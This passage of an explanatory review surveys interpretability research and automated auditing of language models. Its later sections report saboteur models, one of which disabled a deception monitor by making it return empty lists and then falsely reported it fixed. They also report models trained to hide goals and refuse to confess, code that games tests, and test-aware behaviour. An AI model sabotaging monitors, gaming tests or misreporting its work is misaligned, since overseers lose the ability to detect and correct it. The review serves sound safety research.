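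They also used the method on the model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated judge. Its descriptions sometimes referred to known biases in such judges, which helped an AI investigator find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. A dictionary trained on the same ordinary text found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer had an advantage because it began as a copy of that model, so it already had the relevant knowledge in its weights. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later one mentioned particular biases but not the connecting idea.

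Much of the detail in the descriptions is false. According to one description, a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, but it didn't. Broad themes are more often right than names or quotations, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

An FVE of 0.7 probably doesn't mean that 70% of an activation can be put into words, for two reasons. The first is that a description could carry a hidden code. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved, so unreadable strings can convey information about an activation. In the finished versions, however, paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French hardly reduced the FVE, so most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

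The second reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that the reconstructor is built from a copy of the model, so it can supply things that the description never mentions. A musician who reads "the opening of Beethoven's Fifth" on a card can hum the tune, although nobody has put the tune into words. Similarly, if a description says that a text is a playful rhyme about an animal, the reconstructor might reproduce the model's typical activity when it reads such rhymes, which could include an alien feature that usually accompanies them. The FVE therefore measures how well English can identify an activation, which is easier than explaining it.

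The missing 20% to 40% isn't necessarily alien either. Some of it could be noise or details that don't fit into 500 tokens. Some could be readable content that the verbalizer would learn to express with more training, since the FVE was still growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The missing part would also include any concept that has no human counterpart and that ordinary words couldn't evoke. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

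### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) made a second attempt. They looked for the parts of an activation that make the model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change.

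The idea is to nudge the activation at one layer and see how the final layer changes, at the same token and at later ones. In any one text, the effect depends on what the model happens to be doing, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the table the model uses to turn final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A researcher can then list the tokens whose directions best match an activation.

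These lists can reveal things that appear nowhere in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the lists in a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The lists from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers switched to the next word of output.

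The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers defined it as the closest match they could build from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. For the vector that represents a single concept, it typically held the 6% to 7% described earlier, but it accounted for most of the vector's influence on what the model reported. The other 93% had a small, indirect effect. Swapping it had no effect on the model's answer when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the verbalizable part in later layers.

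The 90% of a model's activity that isn't verbalizable may still be possible to put into words. "Verbalizable" here means that the *model* is ready to say a word, and a researcher may have no trouble describing a representation that the model can't readily report. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. It used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the list of words. Once they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. Tense is an ordinary human concept, and the model must have used information about it both times, but that information was in the verbalizable part only when the question called for it.

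Much of the remainder may be routine work of this sort. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude still interacted normally when the verbalizable part was blocked, but it lost its higher-order abilities. Normal conversation requires a lot of grammar and simple recall, and people have good words for most of that. The remainder also includes anything the lens can't express. Each of the lens's directions corresponds to a single token, so it has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name or has no name.

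The 10% from the lens and the 60% to 80% from natural language autoencoders are compatible because they measure different things. A short description can identify an activation well enough for a copy of the model to rebuild most of it, including grammatical details the description leaves out. The lens counts only activity along directions that push the model towards particular words. Neither figure estimates how much a person could understand.

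Where alien concepts are in a model may matter more than how many there are. If the model's deliberate reasoning mostly passes through words it could say, alien concepts elsewhere would have less opportunity to shape its plans. But a model that formed a useful concept with no name might reason with it in a way that this lens couldn't show.

### Do the methods only find what they look for?

Pierucci and colleagues think these results may look human only because of the methods used to get them. They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already had. Pierucci and colleagues suggest this is because of where researchers have been looking.

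Many methods can find only concepts that people have already thought of. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property in a model's activations, needs examples that people have already sorted by that property. Researchers who build a direction for honesty start with honest and dishonest texts. The success of these methods therefore isn't evidence that models lack concepts nobody has thought of.

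Sparse autoencoders are a counterexample, because they train without labels. An entry for an alien concept would reduce reconstruction error just as well as one for coffee. If models were full of alien concepts that were fairly common, sparse and linear, dictionaries should be full of entries that nobody could label. But about two-thirds of the features in the sample from Gemma had excellent labels.

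Pierucci and colleagues reply that people still judge such methods by whether the results make sense to them. This affects which designs researchers keep, because they try different penalties and widths and have good reason to prefer the ones whose features they can read. It also affects what they publish. Templeton and colleagues say they chose their first four examples for having straightforward interpretations. But choosing among designs restricts the results much less than supplying the concepts in advance, because it can't easily remove one kind of entry from a dictionary of millions. Random samples of features avoid the problem of hand-picked examples.

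The two newer methods depend more on human concepts than they appear to. The verbalizer starts by imitating summaries in ordinary English, and a further penalty during training helps keep its text readable. The Jacobian lens can output only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Both would probably describe an alien concept with the closest familiar words, and the reader might never notice that anything was missing. Automated labelling has the same weakness, because the labelling model can nearly always produce some label.

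The most useful test would examine features that behave consistently but have poor labels. An alien concept should look like this, provided that a language model can recognise the pattern in the examples well enough to write more. Tian and colleagues found features with high sensitivity and low label scores. These features mostly seemed readable when the team inspected them, and the team attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. This is evidence against there being many hidden alien features, although the inspection was informal.

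It also covered only features that had passed the filter. The other 7,939 in the original sample were too rare to test or depended on more context than the shortened examples provided. If that dictionary contains alien concepts, they are more likely to be among the excluded features, because a concept that people find hard to describe may well take more than 20 tokens of text to recognise.

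## Do models form concepts that people lack?

Automated labelling starts with a feature and looks for a human description of it. Researchers can also start with human concepts. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people group everyday things and which things they find similar, so researchers can check whether a model's activity follows the same patterns.

### Everyday categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology studies of the 1970s, along with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A dress is typical clothing, and a bandaid much less so. The researchers took the vectors that more than 40 language models use for these words and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is no better than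 chance and 1 is a perfect match. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

The models did much worse on typicality. A model that matched human judgments would place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most of the text-generating models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.15 at the input layer, and it was even lower at the layers that sorted items best into categories.

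Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress their categories more than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where a lower score counts as more efficient. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. If eight items form two groups of four, knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. The other term is the spread, or the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its group, and β sets how much the spread counts. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers took this to mean that models favour compactness, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

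This comparison favors the k-means groups, however, because k-means looks for the groups with the smallest spread, and the formula measures spread in the model's own space, even for the human categories. Almost any grouping from another source would look inefficient by that standard. The score also had no clear relationship to the models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The typicality result is better evidence that the models' concepts differ from people's.

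Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match to human judgements in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", rather than isolated words, and had it name the thing described. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it named the right thing 89% of the time. They then compared the model's activations for the descriptions with several kinds of human judgement.

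The activations put 91% of objects in the category that people had chosen. They also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales, with a median of 0.82. The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People disagree with one another on this task, so even an ideal predictor would reach only about 68%.

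The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. That isn't surprising for a model trained only on text, and Xu and colleagues note that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Here people have concepts that the model partly lacks, which is the reverse of the alien-concept problem.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which numbers the researchers read. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tried two ways of reading the same models, a family called Pythia. For each concept, such as "cat", they had a language model write 400 sentences that mention it and compared these with 1,000 sentences written for other concepts. They called a neuron an expert on cats if its activity could tell the two sets apart. The similarity of two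 concepts was then the overlap between their sets of experts, *A* and *B*:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If "cat" had 100 experts, "dog" had 120 and they shared 60, the overlap would be 60/160, or 0.375. Across 1,000 pairs of words, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings in the largest Pythia model. Agreement between people was only slightly higher, at 0.84. When the researchers used the models' vectors for single words instead, the highest correlation was 0.25.

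The same model's concepts can look very similar to people's or very different, depending on how researchers measure them. A vector for an isolated word combines all the word's meanings, while a few hundred sentences or a description can single out one. Shani and colleagues used single words in their typicality test, which may explain part of the low scores they found. It can't explain all of the gap, because scores didn't improve when they put the words in short prompts.

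The studies also tested different things. Neither of the more favourable ones focused on typicality, and knowing that cats resemble dogs doesn't require knowing which is the more typical pet. Fedzechkina and colleagues' method may somewhat overstate how closely the models' concepts match people's. As they point out, a sentence about cats may also mention dogs, so two concepts could share experts just because people write about them together.

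Still, their models seemed to nest concepts as people do. Of the neurons that were experts on dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs alike, 42% were also experts on "animal". The figure was below 9% for both baselines.

All three studies start from concepts that people already have, so they can't detect concepts that only the model has. A model could match people perfectly on all 1,049 items and still have many concepts that the items don't test.

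### Do models agree with each other?

Xu and colleagues also compared Llama 3 70B with 66 other models. The models that were good at naming things from descriptions arranged their concepts in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from them and from one another. This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which says that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts something similar.

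But bigger models can also look more alike because of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise with a model's depth and width. To correct for this, they shuffled the data to estimate how similar two models would look by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts then disappeared.

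The remaining similarity between models was in which items are close neighbours, not in how close they are. Two models might both place "robin" next to "sparrow" and "finch" but differ in how far they place birds from furniture. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shared neighbours are unlikely to arise by chance. If two unrelated models each have ten nearest neighbours for an item, out of 1,000, we would expect them to share one in only about one case in ten.

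Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the evidence for broader convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so the larger pair has many more chances to produce a good match. Some correction therefore seems necessary, but they showed that correcting the best match can remove the trend in overall similarity. They regard broad convergence as an open question.

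Even complete convergence wouldn't show that people can understand the models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could arrive at the same distinction even if no good human description of it exists. For example, two strong chess programs might choose the same quiet pawn move for the same reason, though no grandmaster can see why. Convergence would still help people trying to read the models, because a concept that recurs in many models is less likely to be an accident of one training run, and they would have to learn it only once. To find out whether models are converging on human concepts, researchers have to include people in the comparison, and the human data so far cover mostly everyday objects and words.

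### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Systems that outperform people are more likely to have concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, so it couldn't pick up human ideas from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that even the best players lack, then tried to teach the concepts to those players.

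When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and ends up preferring one of them. The researchers recorded its activations along the preferred line, $z^+$, and along lines it had rejected, $z^-$. They then looked for a direction *v* on which the preferred line scored higher at each step *t*,

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

while using as few of the numbers in the activation as possible. A direction like this might represent whatever made the plan attractive. The researchers didn't need to know in advance what that was, so the method could find ideas that nobody had named.

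It also produces many useless candidates, so the researchers tried to teach each one to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student practised copying AlphaZero's moves in positions that were strong examples of the concept, then faced new positions of the same kind. If it hadn't learned to choose AlphaZero's moves there, the researchers dropped the candidate. They dropped 97.6% of the candidates this way.

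They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new to human chess. They looked for common patterns in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and separately on games between people, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set of patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 pass both.

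Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Four people is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in sixteen. In the journal version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the grandmaster test preliminary and the result a proof of concept. Some of the improvement could also have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play rather than learning a particular concept.

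Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a superhuman system has concepts that are unfamiliar in the sense used here. The world's best players apparently lacked them and could learn to use them with a little study. But the grandmasters learned from puzzles and solutions, and a player can learn to favour the right kind of move this way without being able to explain what the moves have in common.

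The study provides much less evidence about alien concepts, because the teaching test would have removed most of them. Grandmasters saw only ideas that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The 97.6% of candidates that failed this test weren't necessarily alien. Many were probably not concepts at all, just directions that happened to fit a small number of positions, and others may have been real concepts that the earlier version would have learned with more training. The test could also have let alien concepts through, since the earlier version had the same design as its teacher and might learn things that a person couldn't. The grandmasters' results give no sign that this was common, but the study had too few players and concepts to rule it out.

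### Human chess concepts, layer by layer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different chess program, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They used 1,500 positions that experts had labelled with strategic concepts, and focused on six of those concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). They then trained probes to detect each concept in the model's activations at four of its 18 layers.

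In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. Guessing would give 50% if half the positions contained the concept. Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the model's early representations of the board are much like people's, and that they become more "alien" in layers closer to the choice of a move.

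The fall in accuracy shows that six human concepts are harder to detect in the late layers, but "alien" is the researchers' interpretation. The concepts may be harder to detect because the last layers of a network have to produce an answer. A chess player who has used a knight outpost to find a good move no longer needs to think about outposts while writing the move down, and the same may be true of layer 15. The late layers of Claude likewise switch from intermediate ideas to the next word of output. To show that alien concepts had replaced the human ones, the researchers would have had to find out what the late layers represent.

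Their results also suggest caution in interpreting low accuracy. One of their probes could use the activations at every token, which gave it more information than the others, yet it did worst, at about 57–67% on ordinary chess, compared with 77–86% for the best method. The information must have been there, so the probe presumably failed to learn to use it from so few examples. High accuracy can also mislead. A probe at layer 2 may succeed because a knight outpost is fairly easy to work out from the positions of the pieces, even if the model never uses the idea.

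The researchers also tested their probes on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. The best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on general concepts. That seems plausible, since the model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. But a patchy grasp of human concepts is weak evidence that a model has superhuman concepts of its own.

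### A strange way to add

A representation can also look alien only because nobody has worked it out yet. In one well-known case, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. Activity inside the network rose and fell in waves as the numbers increased, which looks nothing like the addition children learn. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network used these waves to add.

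The network treats each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock face. For a number *a*, it computes the cosine and sine of *wa*, where *w* sets how far the hand moves for each step. It can then combine two numbers with an identity that many people learn at school:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when *c* is correct.

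With one hand, the scores for neighbouring answers are very close together, so the network uses several hands that move at different speeds. An ordinary clock with twelve numbers shows why this helps. Suppose that one hand moves one hour per step and another moves five hours per step:

| Distance from the correct answer | Score with one hand | Score with both hands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
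| 1 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With one hand, the correct answer beats its closest rival by only 0.13. With both hands, it wins by 1.

Once people recognised the waves, they could describe the network faithfully in a few lines of trigonometry instead of a long list of numbers. Learning an unfamiliar concept should shorten a description in this way, although here people already knew the mathematics and were only surprised to find the network using it for addition. The method isn't confined to toy networks. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which language models represent weekdays and months as circles and use them for this sort of arithmetic.

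The case was unusually favourable, though. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so researchers could check them all, and they knew the correct answers in advance. People also tend to publish the puzzles they solve, so we are less likely to hear of any small networks whose methods nobody has worked out.

### Features that biologists can't explain yet

Models of proteins and DNA learn from sequences that nobody can read fluently, so they have less opportunity than language models to copy human concepts. In notes from July 2025, Anthropic reviewed five studies that examined these models' features, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

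Many features match things that biologists already knew. Some are active on the spirals and sheets into which proteins fold, even in Evo 2, a model trained only on DNA. In one of the studies, features matched 49% of the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot, a large protein database. Again, this measures how many human concepts the model has, not what share of its features anyone can explain.

Other features looked wrong at first but turned out to be right. One was active on the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes, and also strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. The researchers examined the protein, checked other databases, and confirmed that it does contain a Nudix box, so the Swiss-Prot entry was incomplete.

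Evo 2 had a feature that was active on viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. It was also active on some stretches that nobody had labelled as viral but that contained genes typical of such viruses. More surprisingly, it was active on CRISPR sequences, in which bacteria store fragments of viral DNA as an immune memory. The feature stayed active when researchers scrambled the stored fragments, but switched off when they scrambled the repeated sequences that separate them. In this setting, it therefore seems to respond to the place where viral DNA is stored, whatever that place contains. The label "viral DNA" would have described the feature well but incompletely.

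One study found features that have no clear biological meaning but help predict how well hamster cells, which drug makers often use, will produce a protein. Anthropic suggests that these features may reflect mechanisms nobody has described yet. They could also be fragments of known properties that the dictionary has split up, or mixtures of several known properties. Finding out which explanation is right will probably take laboratory experiments rather than further study of the model.

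These features are the best candidates in this literature for concepts that people lack, but nothing about them suggests that people couldn't learn them. Many biological mechanisms took decades to discover but can now be explained in a page of a textbook. Anthropic's team read these five early studies in December 2024, so later work may have explained some of the features.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking at senses for which people have few words or none. An electronic nose, for example, records a smell as the changing responses of many gas sensors, and the patterns a model learns from them may not match any human category. Researchers have also trained a model to map odour molecules by how they smell. The map predicts the responses of distantly related animals to the same molecules, so it must reflect something real, even where we have no names for its regions.

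### What about frontier language models?

The studies of everyday categories used models with at most 72 billion parameters. Shani and colleagues couldn't include GPT-5 or Claude, because their method needs access to a model's internal vectors. None of the studies described here examined the internals of a frontier language model while it was doing something that human experts can't do. If Olah's curve is right, unfamiliar concepts should begin to appear in such cases. Pierucci and colleagues argue for such concepts but offer only invented examples.

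AlphaZero may be a poor guide to what researchers would find in language models. These models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on human instructions and preferences, so even Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between the models' concepts and human ones. A language model could exceed human experts without any new concepts, by combining ordinary ones faster and more widely than any person can.

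The overlap between models' concepts and people's could shrink if developers rely more on training that rewards results. Pierucci and colleagues describe several experiments in which small networks had to cooperate on a task. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that networks that started out communicating in human language drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for success, though they could still communicate with each other. Kottur and colleagues found that networks could develop codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret.

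An unreadable code can still express familiar concepts, since an invented word might just mean "red square". Ohmer and colleagues came closer to testing the concepts, and found that a shared code changed how the networks represented visual input, strengthening the distinctions needed for the code. But the researchers had chosen the attributes to be distinguished, so the networks still weren't using concepts that people lacked.

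## What should researchers do if volume is the obstacle?

If people can understand every feature but will never read them all, researchers can have machines do the reading, read only what bears on a particular question, or build dictionaries and models that leave less to read. Researchers have tested the first two approaches mostly on models with a planted problem, so that they can check whether the reader found it.

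### What does machine reading cost?

Language models can label features far more cheaply than people can. If a model needs 50 excerpts of 100 tokens each to label a feature and score the label, at $1 per million tokens, each feature would cost half a cent. If a person earning $50 an hour spends a minute on each feature, each would cost about 83 cents.

| Features | Tokens the model reads | Cost by machine | Cost by hand |
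|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 60 billion | $60,000 | $10 million |
| 1 billion | 5 trillion | $5 million | $833 million |

These prices are assumptions, and a stronger labelling model might cost ten times as much. But a company that trains frontier models can afford even $50 million for a billion labels. Finding the excerpts isn't a serious obstacle either. Collecting twenty examples of a feature that is active once in a billion tokens takes about 20 billion tokens of text, but a single pass through that text can collect examples for every feature.

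Interactions between features cost more to examine. A ten-token prompt has about 1.5 million pairs of active features that could influence each other. If a model used 100 tokens on each pair, explaining one word of output would cost $150. Pruning 90% of the features would leave about 1% of the pairs and reduce the cost to $1.50.

The harder problem is using the labels. A million labels of ten words each total 10 million words, which would take one person about a third of a working year to read. That person would still have only a list, with no explanation of how the features work together. So someone has to condense the labels into a summary, and someone else has to be able to check it.

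Some statements in a summary are much easier to check than others. If the summary identifies a feature for Arabic script, a person can look at the texts that activate it and switch it off to see what happens. But checking a statement that no feature in the list suggests deception requires going through the whole list again. When the list is too long for that, people have to trust the automated reader on the statements that matter most for safety.

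Barez and colleagues suggest having experts review a random sample of automated explanations, perhaps 5%. For 12 million features, that is 600,000 explanations, which would take one expert five working years at a minute each. For a billion features, it would take more than 400 years. A much smaller sample can measure the overall error rate. If 10% of the explanations are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within two percentage points. But if a single wrong explanation among 12 million hides something dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has a one in 12,000 chance of including it.

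Sampling also works less well when the errors have a common cause. One labelling model can repeat the same mistake on every feature of a certain kind, whereas a thousand human readers will make somewhat different mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If developers use automated readings to improve a model and then use that model to produce more readings, scores could rise without anyone understanding the model better.

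### How well do AI agents investigate models?

Researchers can give an AI agent a set of tools and ask it to find out what is wrong with another model, instead of having a model label everything. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three such agents.

One agent investigated a model that developers had trained to have a goal and keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its features. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model. The agent uncovered the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on an early guess within a run, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

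Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would succeed at least once 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined more than four runs, either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the combined answer sometimes left out a correct finding. Anthropic also used this test while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on new cases.

The other two agents did better at narrower jobs. One built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The second held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review.

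Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, each in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stricter than the other. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses at the end was right.

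| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Each gave the agent a wide variety of prompts written by a second language model. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools worked no better than ordinary chat.

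The tools that read or changed activations were less useful. The easiest models to investigate were those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the average was nearly four percentage points lower than with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder helped little on any kind of model.

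One notable exception was among the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation. On one of these, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that don't look inside the model.

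Another case shows why correct labels aren't enough. Researchers had trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The agent saw a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was accurate and relevant. But it then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never guessed that the model was cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same thing with other tools and concluded that it is easier to produce evidence of a behaviour than to identify the behaviour. Agents also neglected tools that could have helped. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never tried it.

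Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same evidence much better. The results show how one small model performed with a particular set of tools, so they don't establish a limit on machine reading. But they do show that an agent can have an accurate description of the right feature and still miss the problem.

### What gets lost in the summary?

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with inside knowledge of the company. Two were harmless, and the other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work.

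To create the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage the company, collected its responses, and removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning. They then trained the saboteurs on what was left. One learned from examples of blatant damage, such as deleting files. The other two learned mostly from subtler examples, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. None of the three was trained to hide what it was doing.

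An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, then wrote a summary and average scores for each model. Sam Bowman, the researcher who usually does this job before a release, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

He got all five right, which would happen by chance one time in 32. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

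The agent's summary and scores identified only the blatant saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against all three saboteurs, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly. But the overall summary omitted this evidence, and the average scores hardly reflected it. For example, if 30 of 2,100 conversations scored 9 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 3, the average would be 3.09. The harmless models also misbehaved fairly often, which made such a small difference even harder to notice. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by going through the highest-scoring conversations himself.

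The agent analysed conversations rather than features, but a machine's summary of a million feature labels could fail in the same way. Every label could be correct and the summary could still leave out the important one. Bowman's method of sorting by score and reading the top results himself was much more reliable in this test. It worked partly because the saboteurs didn't try to hide. The researchers consider the result preliminary and suggest repeating the test with models that conceal their aims or recognise that they are being tested.

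One conversation from the experiment also illustrates a more serious problem with automated readers. A user asked a saboteur to repair a program that monitored other models for deception but kept crashing. The saboteur made the functions that listed signs of deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the program. The program would have run smoothly and found nothing, just as it would if the models were honest.

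Anthropic already uses its current models to help assess new ones, so confidence in a new model depends partly on confidence in the old ones. Barez and colleagues propose checking automated readers with planted features whose meaning is already known, and with features designed to fool them. Researchers could also have several different models label the same features and investigate disagreements. These checks are good at catching readers that make mistakes, but less reliable against a dishonest reader, which might recognise the planted features and label only those correctly.

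Researchers could also ask a model to report on itself. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so accurately. They think such reports can suggest what to investigate but can't show that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that has one might have reason to lie.

### Can people read only the parts that matter?

Researchers who start from a question can often ignore nearly all of a model's features. If they want to know why the model refused a request, they can rank its features by their influence on the refusal and study the top few dozen. Even studying 200 features for an hour each would take only a tenth of a working year.

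Anthropic did something similar when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the system card, the report it published with the model in 2025. The model behaved differently when it noticed signs of a test, which made its good results hard to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found a direction related to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved when it was less likely to suspect a test. They didn't need to understand how the model recognised tests or what most of its other features did. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue that simple methods can work better than complicated ones.

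Another way to narrow the search is to compare a model before and after some stage of its training. The simplest comparison runs the same texts *x* through both versions and averages the difference between their activations:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

Researchers can compare a model with an earlier version of itself and read only the features that further training changed. If the earlier version had a million features and training changed a thousand of them, they have to read only those thousand.

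Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between models' activations before and after additional training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this agent identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the models. But such narrow training seems to change a small and easily readable part of a model, while a developer's full training changes far more. Comparing versions also can't reveal a problem that the earlier one already had, so researchers would have to read the earlier version too to catch it.

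All these methods can find problems, but none can prove that a model has none. If an inspector reads a random sample of 2,100 conversations and finds nothing wrong, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 3 in 2,100, or one in 700. But if the model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of this size will contain no examples 98% of the time. At that rate, a model that has ten million conversations a day would misbehave about a hundred times a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

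Choosing the most suspicious conversations improves the odds of finding a problem, but only if the ranking can detect that kind of problem. Ranking features has the same limit. If researchers rank features by their influence on the model's answers to a set of test questions, a feature that none of the questions activates will have no influence and come last. This could easily happen to a feature for a secret password that unlocks harmful behaviour.

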